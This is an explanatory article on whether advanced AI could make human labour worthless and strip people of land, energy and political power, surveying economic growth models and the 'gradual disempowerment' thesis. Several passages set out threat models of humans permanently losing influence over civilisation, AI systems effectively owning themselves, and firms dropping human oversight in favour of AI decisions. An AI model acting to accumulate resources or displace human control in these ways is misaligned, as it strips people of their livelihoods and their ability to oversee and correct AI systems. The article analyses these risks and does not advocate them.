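# Whether advanced AI would make humans economically irrelevant and cost them land and resources

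## The argument and its main steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people do. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at practically every task. Economists, philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about what would happen to ordinary people in an economy run by such systems. The economy could be enormously productive, and the dispute is about who would control what it produces. Pessimists argue that human labour and human institutions would stop mattering to the economy, and that people could end up controlling little land, energy or material.

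The best-known short form of the pessimistic argument is an analogy. *Homo erectus* and chimpanzees each had their own ways of cooperating, but these gave them no standing with the species that surpassed them. The underlying principle is that when one species becomes far more intelligent than another, it builds its own systems for sharing, trading and producing instead of joining the other's, and the less intelligent species ends up on whatever land nobody else has a use for. On this reasoning, people should not expect secure property rights in an economic system they can neither understand nor contribute to.

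The image of such a system comes from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), which imagines an "Economics 2.0", a form of commerce that machines devise and no ordinary human can take part in. In *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, a scholarly article on the novel, Mariusz Marszalski observes that every school of economic thought has taken the needs of biological humans as the purpose of an economy, and that Stross's invention drops this purpose. The comfortable alternative comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where benevolent superintelligent "Minds" keep people in luxury out of goodwill, not in exchange for anything people could offer.

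An analogy with chimpanzees does not explain how advanced AI would cost humans their land and resources. Chimpanzees never had wages, title deeds or votes, so their fate cannot show how people would lose them. Judging the argument requires spelling out the steps between the arrival of advanced AI and that loss.

### Five steps

1. AI systems surpass people at all productive work.
2. Human labour loses its market value, so that a person's work sells for less than it costs to keep that person alive.
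3. AI systems, and the firms that run on them, trade mainly with one another.
4. Human institutions such as courts, parliaments and customs of fair dealing lose their hold on those systems.
5. Land, energy and materials pass from human uses to AI uses.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues defend a longer argument with a similar structure, which covers culture as well as the economy and the state. The steps are different kinds of claims, and no single body of evidence can test them all.

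| Step | Kind of claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at all work | Technological | Measurements of AI systems; forecasts |
| Human labour loses its value | Economic | Growth models; wage and employment data; experiments on what buyers pay for human-made goods |
| AI systems trade mainly with one another | Economic | Models of trade; experiments with AI traders |
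| Human institutions lose their hold | Political | Reasoning about property; the records of other species and of dispossessed peoples |
| Land and resources pass to AI uses | Economic if through prices, political if through force or law | Models of land and energy prices; models of trade and theft; the record of dispossessed peoples |

The argument depends on the forecast that AI will surpass people at all work, and surpassing them at most of it may not be enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, finds that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped early, a few tasks that machines could not do might keep wages up.

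Human labour can still have value when machines are better at it. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. That lost work is the opportunity cost of her typing, meaning the best alternative use of her time. His opportunity cost is lower, so he has a comparative advantage in typing even though he is worse at it. The same reasoning would find some work for people in an economy full of superintelligent machines, but it would not guarantee a wage that anyone could live on. The secretary also needs a room to work in and land to grow his food. If machines could earn more from both, an employer who paid him enough to cover them would lose money. Humans would be economically irrelevant, in the strict sense, if nobody who controls resources gained by employing or trading with them. The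 pessimist has to show that the cost of the space and land people need is high enough to bring this about.

Even if wages collapsed, AI systems would still have human customers if people continued to own the machines and spend the profits. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in the United States. Human buyers would become marginal only if AI systems, or firms that put all their earnings into more machines, did most of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues think this is possible. They imagine an economy devoted almost entirely to vast computing infrastructure and to calculations that serve no human purpose, in which some AI systems may in effect own themselves.

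Falling wages do not establish the political claim about institutions either. Pensioners earn no wages, and courts still protect their savings. Kulveit and colleagues argue instead from incentives: a government that lives on taxes from AI profits rather than from its citizens' labour has little reason to ensure that those citizens have a voice. This is plausible, but by their own account nobody has ever seen a society that did not rely on human work and thought, so there is no direct historical test of it.

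### Wages, capital and rent

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to wages. The rest goes to the owners of land and of capital, which includes machines, buildings, software and chips. Kulveit and colleagues put the American labour share at around 60% and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. They illustrate its importance with a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them working for their own gain, bring it to a customer who can pay for it mainly by doing useful work too.

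Wages can rise even when the labour share falls. If *Y* is national income, *s* the labour share and *N* the number of workers, the average wage is *w* = *sY*/*N*. In an economy with an income of 100 and a labour share of 60%, workers together receive 60. If AI raises income to 1,000 while the labour share drops to 10%, workers receive 100 and are better off, even though the owners' income has gone from 40 to 900. If the share drops to 3% instead, workers receive 30, half of what they had. Whether wages rise therefore depends on whether income grows faster than the labour share shrinks, and economists build growth models largely to work out when it would.

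Economists use "rent" to mean the payment for using a fixed factor, an input whose supply investment cannot increase. Land is the standard example. Manufacturers can meet higher demand for chips by building more factories, which brings the price back down, but nobody can make more land, so higher demand raises the rent its owners collect. In the hopeful picture of a fully automated economy, everybody becomes a rentier, someone who lives on income from property and not from work.

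The subsistence wage is the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. It has to cover food, warmth and shelter, which all require land and energy, so it rises when land and energy become more expensive. Workers could then afford more and more manufactured goods but not enough food. Kulveit and colleagues describe this outcome, in which rising prices for basic resources make necessities unaffordable while total output keeps growing.

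### Four separate losses

People could lose their wages, their ownership of property, their political power, or their physical control over land and machines. They could lose some of these and keep others. Someone who retires on income from shares no longer earns wages but still owns property, and a citizen without any property still has a little political power through voting.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilisation could fail, describes one outcome in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. To meet the paper's definition, people must lose the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines is not enough, since people delegate all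 the time and keep the power to change the terms.

Whoever can run, guard or switch off a thing has physical control of it, even if someone else legally owns it. Simon Lermen's essay *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) relies on this distinction. Lermen imagines the chief executive of an AI company who has made a powerful AI serve his own intentions, and thinks he would not step down just because the board pointed out its legal right to remove him. More generally, Lermen argues that if you own a great deal and somebody else has much more power, you will probably lose what you own. The example is persuasive about one actor with overwhelming force. It is less clear what would happen where many AI systems and many owners hold one another in check, and a market in which AI systems trade with one another looks more like this second case.

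The order of the losses also matters. People who have lost only their wages can vote to tax machines and live on the proceeds. If they have already lost their political power, they can't, and they keep their remaining property only as long as others choose not to take it.

### Being outbid and expropriation

Humans could lose land and resources in two ways. One is being outbid legally, as when a family's lease runs out and they have to move because a data-centre company offers the landlord three times the rent. The other is expropriation, the loss of property by force, by changed law or by confiscatory taxes, as when a government takes a farmer's field for a road and pays a fraction of its value.

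High prices alone cannot take land from an owner who refuses to sell, though expropriation can. Being outbid endangers tenants and anyone who has to compete with machines to buy food and fuel. Owners gain from the same bidding, as the landlord does in the example. If they lease their land to the machines, it passes to AI uses, but they grow rich from it, which makes their position very different from the chimpanzee's. The harm done by rising prices therefore depends a good deal on how many people own land, or shares in something that rises in value along with it.

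Taxes can make expropriation look like a voluntary sale. Suppose a government taxes land according to what it could earn in its most profitable use. A flat with room for several hundred racks of servers is then taxed as if it held them, and an owner on an ordinary income has to sell. The owner gets the market price and the sale looks voluntary, but the change in the law forced it, so the case belongs with expropriation.

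Distinguishing the risk of being outbid for land from the risk of having it seized prevents much misunderstanding, because a reply to one may not answer the other. *The case for AI property rights* argues that expropriation is unattractive because everyone fears being next. This does not help a tenant who is outbid by a company that obeys property law. Evidence that machines could do without farmland would reassure the tenant, but it would leave open whether a much stronger party might take what it wanted anyway.

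### Why the argument does not depend on a hostile AI

Kulveit and colleagues base their whole case on impersonal competitive pressures and assume no coordinated seizure of power. A company can price a family out of its home, for example, without knowing that the family exists. Firms that insist on close human oversight are outcompeted by firms that let AI systems decide. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system requires only the computing resources to run it. Employing people also means complying with minimum wages and safety standards and paying social security contributions, and there are few equivalents for using AI. Once people expect machines to take over a task, they stop investing in learning it, which hastens their replacement by machines.

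Each of these choices may be sensible for the person who makes it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise observes that decisions to delegate can be reasonable one by one but together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. Making AI obedient does not solve this on its own, because a system that faithfully serves the data-centre company will bid for the family's land all the more effectively.

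Expropriation requires someone to take something. A human government or firm could do so with the help of AI, using means that the law already tolerates, such as small print, lobbying and the capture of regulators. The pessimist must assume that goodwill towards people will be too weak to offset all this. With enough goodwill, an AI economy would support people whatever their labour was worth, as in Banks's novels.

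### How it differs from a forecast of unemployment

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Even with a calculator, people still had to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave them little other work to move to. So far, the pessimistic argument is the same as a forecast of mass unemployment.

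The usual answer to unemployment is redistribution, in which a government taxes those with income and supports those without. This works only if the government still answers to the unemployed and the money it pays them still buys food and housing. The first condition is in doubt if institutions lose their power, and the second is in doubt if land and energy go to AI uses.

Even if redistribution succeeded, it might solve only part of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that appears wealthy, from relative disempowerment, in which people keep or increase their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the relative case, benefit payments would arrive on time and GDP would rise, but people would have less and less say in what the economy produced.

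## Growth models of wages when machines can do all work

In nearly all economic models where machines can do every job, labour's share of income falls towards zero. The models give different results for wages, which matter more than the labour share to people who have to pay for food and rent.

### Wages measured in compute

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from two premises. AGI exists, so for every kind of work there is some finite amount of compute that can do it. The world's stock of compute also keeps growing without limit. The quantity of any kind of work that gets done is then

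*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is the human labour that goes into it, *Q* is the compute that goes into it, and *α* is the compute it takes to replace one worker. If it takes 50 units of compute to replace a translator, then three translators and 200 units of compute together do the work of seven translators. For some work *α* may be enormous. Restrepo suggests that enough computing could make up for a machine therapist's lack of human warmth, but perhaps at such a cost that nobody would bother.

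Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the quantity of that work, or the value of an extra hour of it, also grows without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and doing science. Work is supplementary if the economy could grow for ever with a fixed amount of it while its price stayed within bounds. Restrepo's examples include hospitality, crafts, literature, judging and academic economics.

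Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people grew food and machines did everything else. The machines would multiply but the farmers would not, so food would become scarcer relative to other goods. Its price would rise until owners of compute could profit by using some of their compute for farming. The value of supplementary work never rises this way, so people may remain the only ones doing some of it.

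Before this point, labour and compute multiply each other's value: a factory with no workers makes nothing, and better machines make each worker worth more. Once compute does all the bottleneck work, a human worker merely saves some compute. A translator who turns up for work frees 50 units for use elsewhere. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, total output becomes a simple sum:

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

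Here *Q* is all the compute in the economy, *A* is the output per unit of compute, and *H* is the compute needed to replace all human workers if each did the hardest-to-replicate work they can do. Adding machines still increases output, but it no longer makes anyone's labour more valuable.

In this model, the translator's wage settles at 50 × *A*, the value of the compute that would replace her. No employer would pay more when compute can do the same job for that price, and competition between employers stops them from paying less. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than their replacement cost, because if they earned more, somebody would automate the job.

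In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can be no higher than *H*/(*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the economy's computing power and *H* is the computing power needed to replicate all human work. Since *Q* grows and *H* does not, this share tends to zero, and Restrepo concludes that the economy would eventually lose little if people stopped working.

### How much compute people amount to

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains would perform between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27. All the world's computers together performed about 10^21 operations a second in early 2023, by one estimate. The ceiling on the labour share would fall to a half only once machine compute matched human compute, which would require machine compute to grow by a factor of between 80,000 and 8 million.

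| Growth in world compute from 10^21 | Highest possible labour share, brain at 10^16 | Highest possible labour share, brain at 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 times | 50% | 99% |
| 8 million times | 1% | 50% |
| 800 million times | 0.01% | 1% |

By Restrepo's figures, world compute grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and early 2023. At that pace, it would match human compute between 2049 and 2060. Restrepo also cites a long-run limit on compute of 10^54 operations a second, and human compute is negligible by comparison on either estimate of its size.

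These dates depend heavily on the brain estimate, which is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Restrepo puts its lower end at 10^15, which would reduce the minimum growth required in compute from 80,000 times to 8,000. A more serious problem is that *α* measures the computation a machine needs for a job, which may be very different from what a brain uses. Korinek and Suh (2024) point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that a computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while the brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. If machines needed a thousandth of a brain's computation for a typical job, compute would have to grow only 80 to 8,000 times.

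The brain estimate matters much less for how well people live. If every job turned out to need a thousandth of the compute, each unit of compute would produce a thousand times as much. Employing the translator would save fewer units, but each would be worth proportionally more, so her wage would buy the same goods. Her wage would fall behind only if the compute needed for her job fell by a larger proportion than the compute needed for other jobs.

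### Why average wages might rise

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn more after AGI than before it. If a representative 1% of the workforce moved into a zone without AI and worked as people did before AGI, they would produce 1% of the old output. The wider economy would lose what they had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If that output were worth more than their wages, the move would raise total production, and in an efficient market it would already have happened. Average wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

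This proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A real zone without AI would also need fields and electricity, and would have to outbid AI firms for them. Restrepo acknowledges this and answers that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that even if it did not, total income from wages and land would still rise. In that case people who own land would benefit, but someone who lives on wages alone could still lose.

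In *Discussion*, a comment published with the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept much of its framework but doubt its favorable conclusion for workers. The proof compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and its workers benefit from their machines. Moving from here to full automation could therefore lower wages, even if wages in both cases are higher than they would be without machines. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of a job.

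Thompson and colleagues also question the production function, which assumes that doubling labour and compute doubles output. Output might not double if there aren't enough rare minerals or if customers already have all they want. However, they think Restrepo's definition of AGI is stricter than necessary. Machines may be unable to replace professional athletes, since fans pay to watch human struggle, but Restrepo's results hold as long as machines can do enough kinds of work for output to keep growing.

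Their doubts about timing are harder to assess. They report that microprocessor performance per dollar grew 48% a year in 1994–2004 but 8% a year in 2008–2013. Those figures are old and leave out the specialised chips that run AI, which kept improving for longer. They also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, which counts against their doubts.

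### Wages that rise and then collapse

Some historical evidence supports the idea that wages can grow while the labour share shrinks. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. They estimate that further automation would raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they examine. But in their theory, wages peak at a certain labour share, and automation that pushes the share below that level lowers wages.

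Korinek and Suh show how wages could peak and then collapse. They divide all work into very small tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, but machines can only do those up to some frontier. The tasks are complements, so having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

Early automation benefits workers. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the others, and more of everything gets done. Since only people can do the remaining tasks, they collect most of the gain. As automation advances, though, machines are spread over more tasks while workers crowd into fewer. Eventually there are as many workers per human task as units of capital per automated task, and labour is no longer scarcer than capital. With *K* units of capital and *L* workers, this happens when machines can do a fraction *K*/(*K* + *L*) of all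 tasks. From then on, a worker earns exactly what a unit of capital earns.

In one example, each worker has ten units of capital and the tasks are strong complements. The calculated wage climbs to nearly seven times its starting level by the time machines can do about 82% of tasks. It then drops by about 85%, reaching its lowest point when machines can do ten elevenths of tasks, or 91%. The remaining 9% still need people, but there are far too many workers for them.

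At its lowest point, the wage is the same as in an economy with no automation. This reconciles Restrepo's proof with the objection from Thompson and colleagues, because workers under full automation may well earn no less than workers without machines but still only a small fraction of what they earned when wages peaked.

Saving can delay the collapse. If investors build machines fast enough, capital stays plentiful relative to labour and wages keep rising, so the outcome depends on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

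| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

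Once machines can do every task, no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. Avoiding this requires an endless supply of tasks that machines cannot do or that society reserves for people. Korinek and Suh call the reserved tasks "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests and judges as examples. Even an endless supply of tasks that machines cannot do would not be enough if land or minerals limited how much capital could accumulate.

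In a lecture on this work, Anton Korinek adds that we should expect some delay because only 10 to 20% of the economy consists of purely cognitive work. Even if a machine could outthink everyone, most jobs could not be automated until robots were built. Restrepo similarly finds that wages adjust smoothly when a shortage of compute limits automation. But if compute is already plentiful and the algorithms arrive suddenly, people's pay drops as soon as a machine learns the last task that only they could do.

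### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists respond to predictions that labour will become worthless by citing comparative advantage, the principle that explains why a lawyer can gain by employing a secretary even if she does secretarial work faster herself. Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, extends this principle to machines that outperform people at everything.

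Suppose that a machine and a person can each spend a day making either circuit boards or bread.

| | Circuit boards in a day | Loaves in a day | Boards given up for each loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The machine is 20 times as productive as the person at baking and 1,000 times as productive at making boards. Its owner gives up 10 boards for each loaf it bakes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a board. If they trade at 5 boards a loaf, the person can bake five loaves in a day and sell two of them for 10 boards, which would have taken ten days to make. The owner gets two loaves for 10 boards instead of 20. Both gain, even though the machine is better at both jobs.

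Tabarrok adds that over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and better communications put ordinary workers in competition with many millions more people, including a growing number who were better than them at any task, yet ordinary incomes rose. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because those rivals cost at least as much to feed and house as anyone else, and nobody could copy them like software.

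Under comparative advantage, machines and humans can end up doing some of the same jobs, because when one side of a trade is very large, it makes both goods. Restrepo points out that David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist behind the principle, never promised that they would do separate jobs, though people sometimes read it that way. With a million machines for every person, human bakers could not come close to meeting the demand for bread, so some of the machines would bake. The price of a loaf would settle at 10 boards, the cost to a machine's owner. That is the highest price the person could hope for, so their day would be worth five loaves, a twentieth of a machine's day, however rich the economy became.

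Five loaves may not be enough to live on. Suppose the land and energy needed to feed, house and warm the person could instead run a machine for a tenth of a day. Machine owners would pay up to ten loaves for that land and energy. The person would then gain from every trade and still be unable to afford to stay alive, unless he already owned the land. One reader of Tabarrok's essay concluded that it would make more sense to use the resources for a human's upkeep to produce more AI labour. Another noted that around a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though comparative advantage applies to everybody. Tabarrok has since conceded that the theory does not guarantee higher wages. The defence then depends on how cheap AI labour becomes, which cannot be predicted from comparative advantage.

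### The cost of employing people among machines

The bread example also leaves out the time and effort involved in buying work from a person. Employers have to explain the work, wait for it, check it and correct the mistakes. In a 2026 conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that future production lines would suit only AI labour, which might think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form that no person could follow. Trammell agreed that a person doing a tenth of a job could lower the quality or speed of the whole, as unreliable AI does now.

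*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a mild version of this problem. In its model, a firm may give AI a step that a person does better because AI already handles the steps on either side. The paper finds the corresponding pattern in existing data, where AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

A model from Google DeepMind makes it possible to put numbers on the cost. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate how well a worker performs tasks from how well he or she coordinates with others. In their illustrative example, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is

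*C* × e^(1.75*m*/(1+*m*)) × (1+*m*)^(*k*−1)

where *C* is the team's competence and *k* its average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When *k* is below 1, the last term shrinks with every new colleague, so there is a best size for the firm. Coders and writers in the example have a *k* of 0.75, which makes the best size six people. When *k* is above 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker.

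Suppose that AI agents had a *k* of 1.05, and that a person with a *k* of 0.75 was as good as they were at every task. Adding this person to a firm of ten agents would raise its output by about half of what one agent produces. Adding the same person to a firm of a thousand agents would reduce its output by about as much as one agent produces, because the person would make coordination slightly worse for a thousand colleagues. The larger firm would lose money even if the person worked for free, so the gains from trade that comparative advantage was supposed to guarantee would have disappeared.

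This is a calculation from an invented formula, and Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. They think today's AI systems still coordinate poorly, and cite tests in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70%. In their model, a coder who cannot write and a writer who cannot code have a competence of 1.8 each when working alone and 5 as a pair. Teams of specialists can therefore compete with an AI that beats each member individually, as long as the AI doesn't also coordinate much better than they do. A large AI firm with no use for human employees could still buy finished goods from a human firm, because the humans' poor coordination would slow down only their own firm.

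### Paying for human involvement

The models so far assume that customers care only about the product. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that people also pay for the involvement of other people, and predicts that spending will move towards what he calls the relational sector, where the human is part of what the customer buys. He sees an early sign of this at Starbucks. Making coffee is easy to mechanise, and the company tried automating more of it with fewer staff, but decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas for each shop. In medicine, a machine might do the paperwork and even the diagnosis, while patients still pay for a doctor to break the news.

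The argument depends on what people buy as they grow richer. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became cheap and people could eat only so much, so they spent more of their money on manufactured goods and then on services. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts, with changing prices explaining the rest. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also thinks that people want some things because others can't have them, and that this desire is hard to satisfy fully. Imas reports an experiment in which exclusivity added more to the value of human-made art prints than of AI-made ones.

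Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that even a mild taste for human work could have a large effect. Let a person's satisfaction be

10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services, such as concerts. Machines can supply up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. Now hold *L* at 1 and let *K* grow. When *K* is 1, about 9% of spending goes to human services. The figure is 52% when *K* is 5, and 99% when *K* is 10. By then machine-made goods are so plentiful that another helping is worth almost nothing, and nearly all spending goes on the concerts.

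Trammell doubts that this will happen, because machines would not keep making the same goods. Superintelligent machines would presumably be very good at inventing new ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. But growth since then has brought new goods such as cars and smartphones, and singers still receive almost none of the spending. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soft drink sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today, as rivals invented other drinks.

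Human services also take up the customer's time. Going to a concert means giving up an evening of whatever machines offer instead, and if that is good enough, people might turn down even a free concert. Savings habits matter too, because people who always want more machines, whether to explore space or to be richer than their neighbours, will reinvest more than those who spend their money on dancers and chefs, and will come to own most of the wealth.

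Imas replies that the labour share may fall, and that he claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. That sector includes nurses, teachers and childcare workers as well as artists, and already employs nearly 50 million Americans. Trammell's argument about the labour share is stronger. Research that both of them cite finds that the rich spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods than the poor do at any given time, yet the American labour share has fallen as the country has grown richer. But a small share of a vast economy could still pay good wages, so Trammell's reply does not refute Imas on jobs.

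Patel observes that money leaves the trade in human services. A barista spends part of her wages on machine-made goods, but the machines that make them don't buy coffee served by a human. Unless people also receive income from the machine economy, the money circulating among them will run out. The relational sector therefore depends on people owning capital or receiving a share of its returns.

### Property rights in the models

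The models assume that people own the capital and land. In Korinek and Suh's model, one representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, the household grows richer because its income from capital rises by more than its wages fall. With only one household, the model can't show anyone going hungry when wages fall. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, and he suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource. His reassurance about land also depends on people owning it: "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

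Imas told Patel that none of his and Trammell's models include political economy. The models leave out theft, lobbying, changes to the tax code and defiance of courts, and they assume that workers receive the full value of what they add. Thompson and colleagues regard this as a real weakness, because great inequality could give the shareholders of AI firms enough political power to change how the economy distributes its income. A family with shares in a data centre could live comfortably through the wage collapse that Korinek and Suh describe, as long as someone still enforced its claim to the dividends.

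## How land and energy could pass to machines through prices

The growth models described so far mostly assume that investors can produce more of whatever the economy needs, but they can't produce more land. In a model that includes land, machines can both lower people's wages and raise their rents without anyone breaking the law.

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, describes such an economy with the equation

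*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

Here *L* is labour from people or AI systems, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, *W* is land, and *A* is productivity, the general level of technology. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, the exponents are also the shares of income that go to workers, owners of capital and landowners.

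Because AGI can do any job, Barnett adds each AI worker to *L*. Investors can keep adding AI workers and building factories for them, but the amount of land stays the same. Each new worker has less land to work with and adds less to output than the one before.

Suppose that *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, and that investors multiply labour and capital by 1,000. Output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 500, but there are 1,000 times as many workers, so the wage halves. Landowners still receive a tenth of all income and own the same number of acres, so the rent on each acre rises as much as output, about 500 times. If productivity also doubles, the wage returns to its old level and rent rises to about 1,000 times what it was.

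How this affects a person depends on whether they own land. For example, a worker might earn 30,000 a year and use a small field that rents for 300.

| | Wage | Rent of the field | Income of a worker who owns the field and lets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30,000 | 300 | 30,300 |
| Labour and capital up 1,000 times | 15,000 | 150,000 | 165,000 |
| Productivity doubles as well | 30,000 | 300,000 | 330,000 |

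The tenant loses the field in both of the later cases. A year's wage used to rent a hundred such fields and now rents a tenth of one. Better technology does not help the tenant rent more land, because in Barnett's equation the wage divided by the rent per acre is *aW*/(*cL*), which does not include the technology term *A*. Technology does help workers buy produced goods. If food needs no more land than the average product, a worker whose wage has recovered can buy as much food as before, but cannot afford land for a house.

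### The missing floor under wages

For thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, population growth had a similar effect. As more people worked the same land, wages fell until they barely kept workers alive. Economists call this pattern Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798. Wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers then died, labour became scarcer, and pay rose again.

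Barnett argues that AI workers remove this floor under wages. Labour would not become scarce if people starved, because AI systems would keep supplying it. Investors would add AI workers as long as each one earned more than it cost to run, so wages could fall to that cost, which Barnett expects to be below what a person needs to survive. Even if its hardware were no more energy-efficient than a brain, an AI that never tired or lost concentration would get more done with the same energy.

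Land scarcity alone lowers wages slowly in this model. With *c* at 0.1 and no improvement in technology, labour and capital would have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut the wage to a tenth. Wages could fall faster if AI workers multiply before investors can build other kinds of capital. If labour grows 1,000-fold while capital and land stay the same, the wage drops by about 94%. Barnett considers this plausible because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and slow permitting.

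Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. He is still broadly optimistic about how people will live, since they could have income from investments, welfare payments or charity. He adds that they might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and that wages would then be too low to support them.

### Why Barnett and Restrepo disagree about wages

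Restrepo's proof that average wages end up no lower than before AGI assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In a post on when full automation lowers wages, Trammell works out how such assumptions affect wages when machines substitute perfectly for people. Adding more of these machines leaves wages unchanged if doubling labour and capital doubles output, but lowers wages if output less than doubles, as happens when land is scarce.

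Trammell thinks many people unknowingly assume the second case when they ask why anyone would pay them a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. But a kilowatt-hour that can do a day's skilled work is worth a day's skilled wage, as with compute in Restrepo's model. The worker's pay falls only if having many robots makes each additional worker less productive, for example by leaving less land and fewer minerals for each.

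Trammell considers this effect weak at present, because only a small part of world income pays for natural resources. Barnett's model supports this judgement. Multiplying labour and capital by 1,000 lowers the wage by half if land's share of income is 10%, but by only 29% if it is 5%. Slow productivity growth would also be enough to offset the loss. If labour and capital grew by 50% a year, productivity would have to grow by about 4% a year to keep the wage steady with a land share of 10%, or about 2% with a share of 5%.

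Land's share of income may not stay small, though. Barnett's equation holds it constant, which assumes that producers can fairly easily use more labour and machinery in place of land. If they can't, landowners receive a growing share of income as machines multiply, and wages fall faster than in the example. Barnett commented that he and Trammell gave almost the same conditions for falling wages. They differ mainly on how likely those conditions are.

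Trammell also describes how wages could collapse without a shortage of land. In his model, investors can put capital either into machines that work alone or into tools for human workers. As the machines improve, investors move capital out of the tools until both uses earn the same return. In a simple version, where tools and labour contribute equally to what people produce, if the machines become ten times as productive, human workers end up with a hundredth of their previous tools and a tenth of their previous wage. Wages rise instead if the tools improve as quickly as the machines.

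### Objections to Barnett's forecast

AI should speed up innovation, which is one reason to doubt the forecast. Wages have risen since the Industrial Revolution because technology improved faster than land became scarce. Barnett accepts that this could continue for many years after AGI, but argues that it cannot continue forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to expect growth to end eventually, but it gives very little evidence about whether it will end within the hundred years his forecast covers.

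Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, objects to treating AI as simply more human labour. To be a perfect substitute for people, AI would have to outperform them by the same ratio at everything. An AI that does the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists is an imperfect substitute, and its owners gain when people do some of the economics. Tabarrok points out that labour economists find that even high-skilled and low-skilled people are not perfect substitutes for each other. Wages could still fall if automation made people's products cheap enough. His worst case is a world of fairly expensive robots with roughly human intelligence, which would replace many workers without making the economy much richer.

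Tabarrok's objection makes a fall in wages less certain, but it does not protect tenants from rising rents. Trammell finds that when land is scarce and machines are imperfect substitutes for workers, wages may rise or fall. In either case, land becomes more expensive if machines can use it profitably, and a worker whose pay had doubled would still be outbid if rents had risen a hundredfold.

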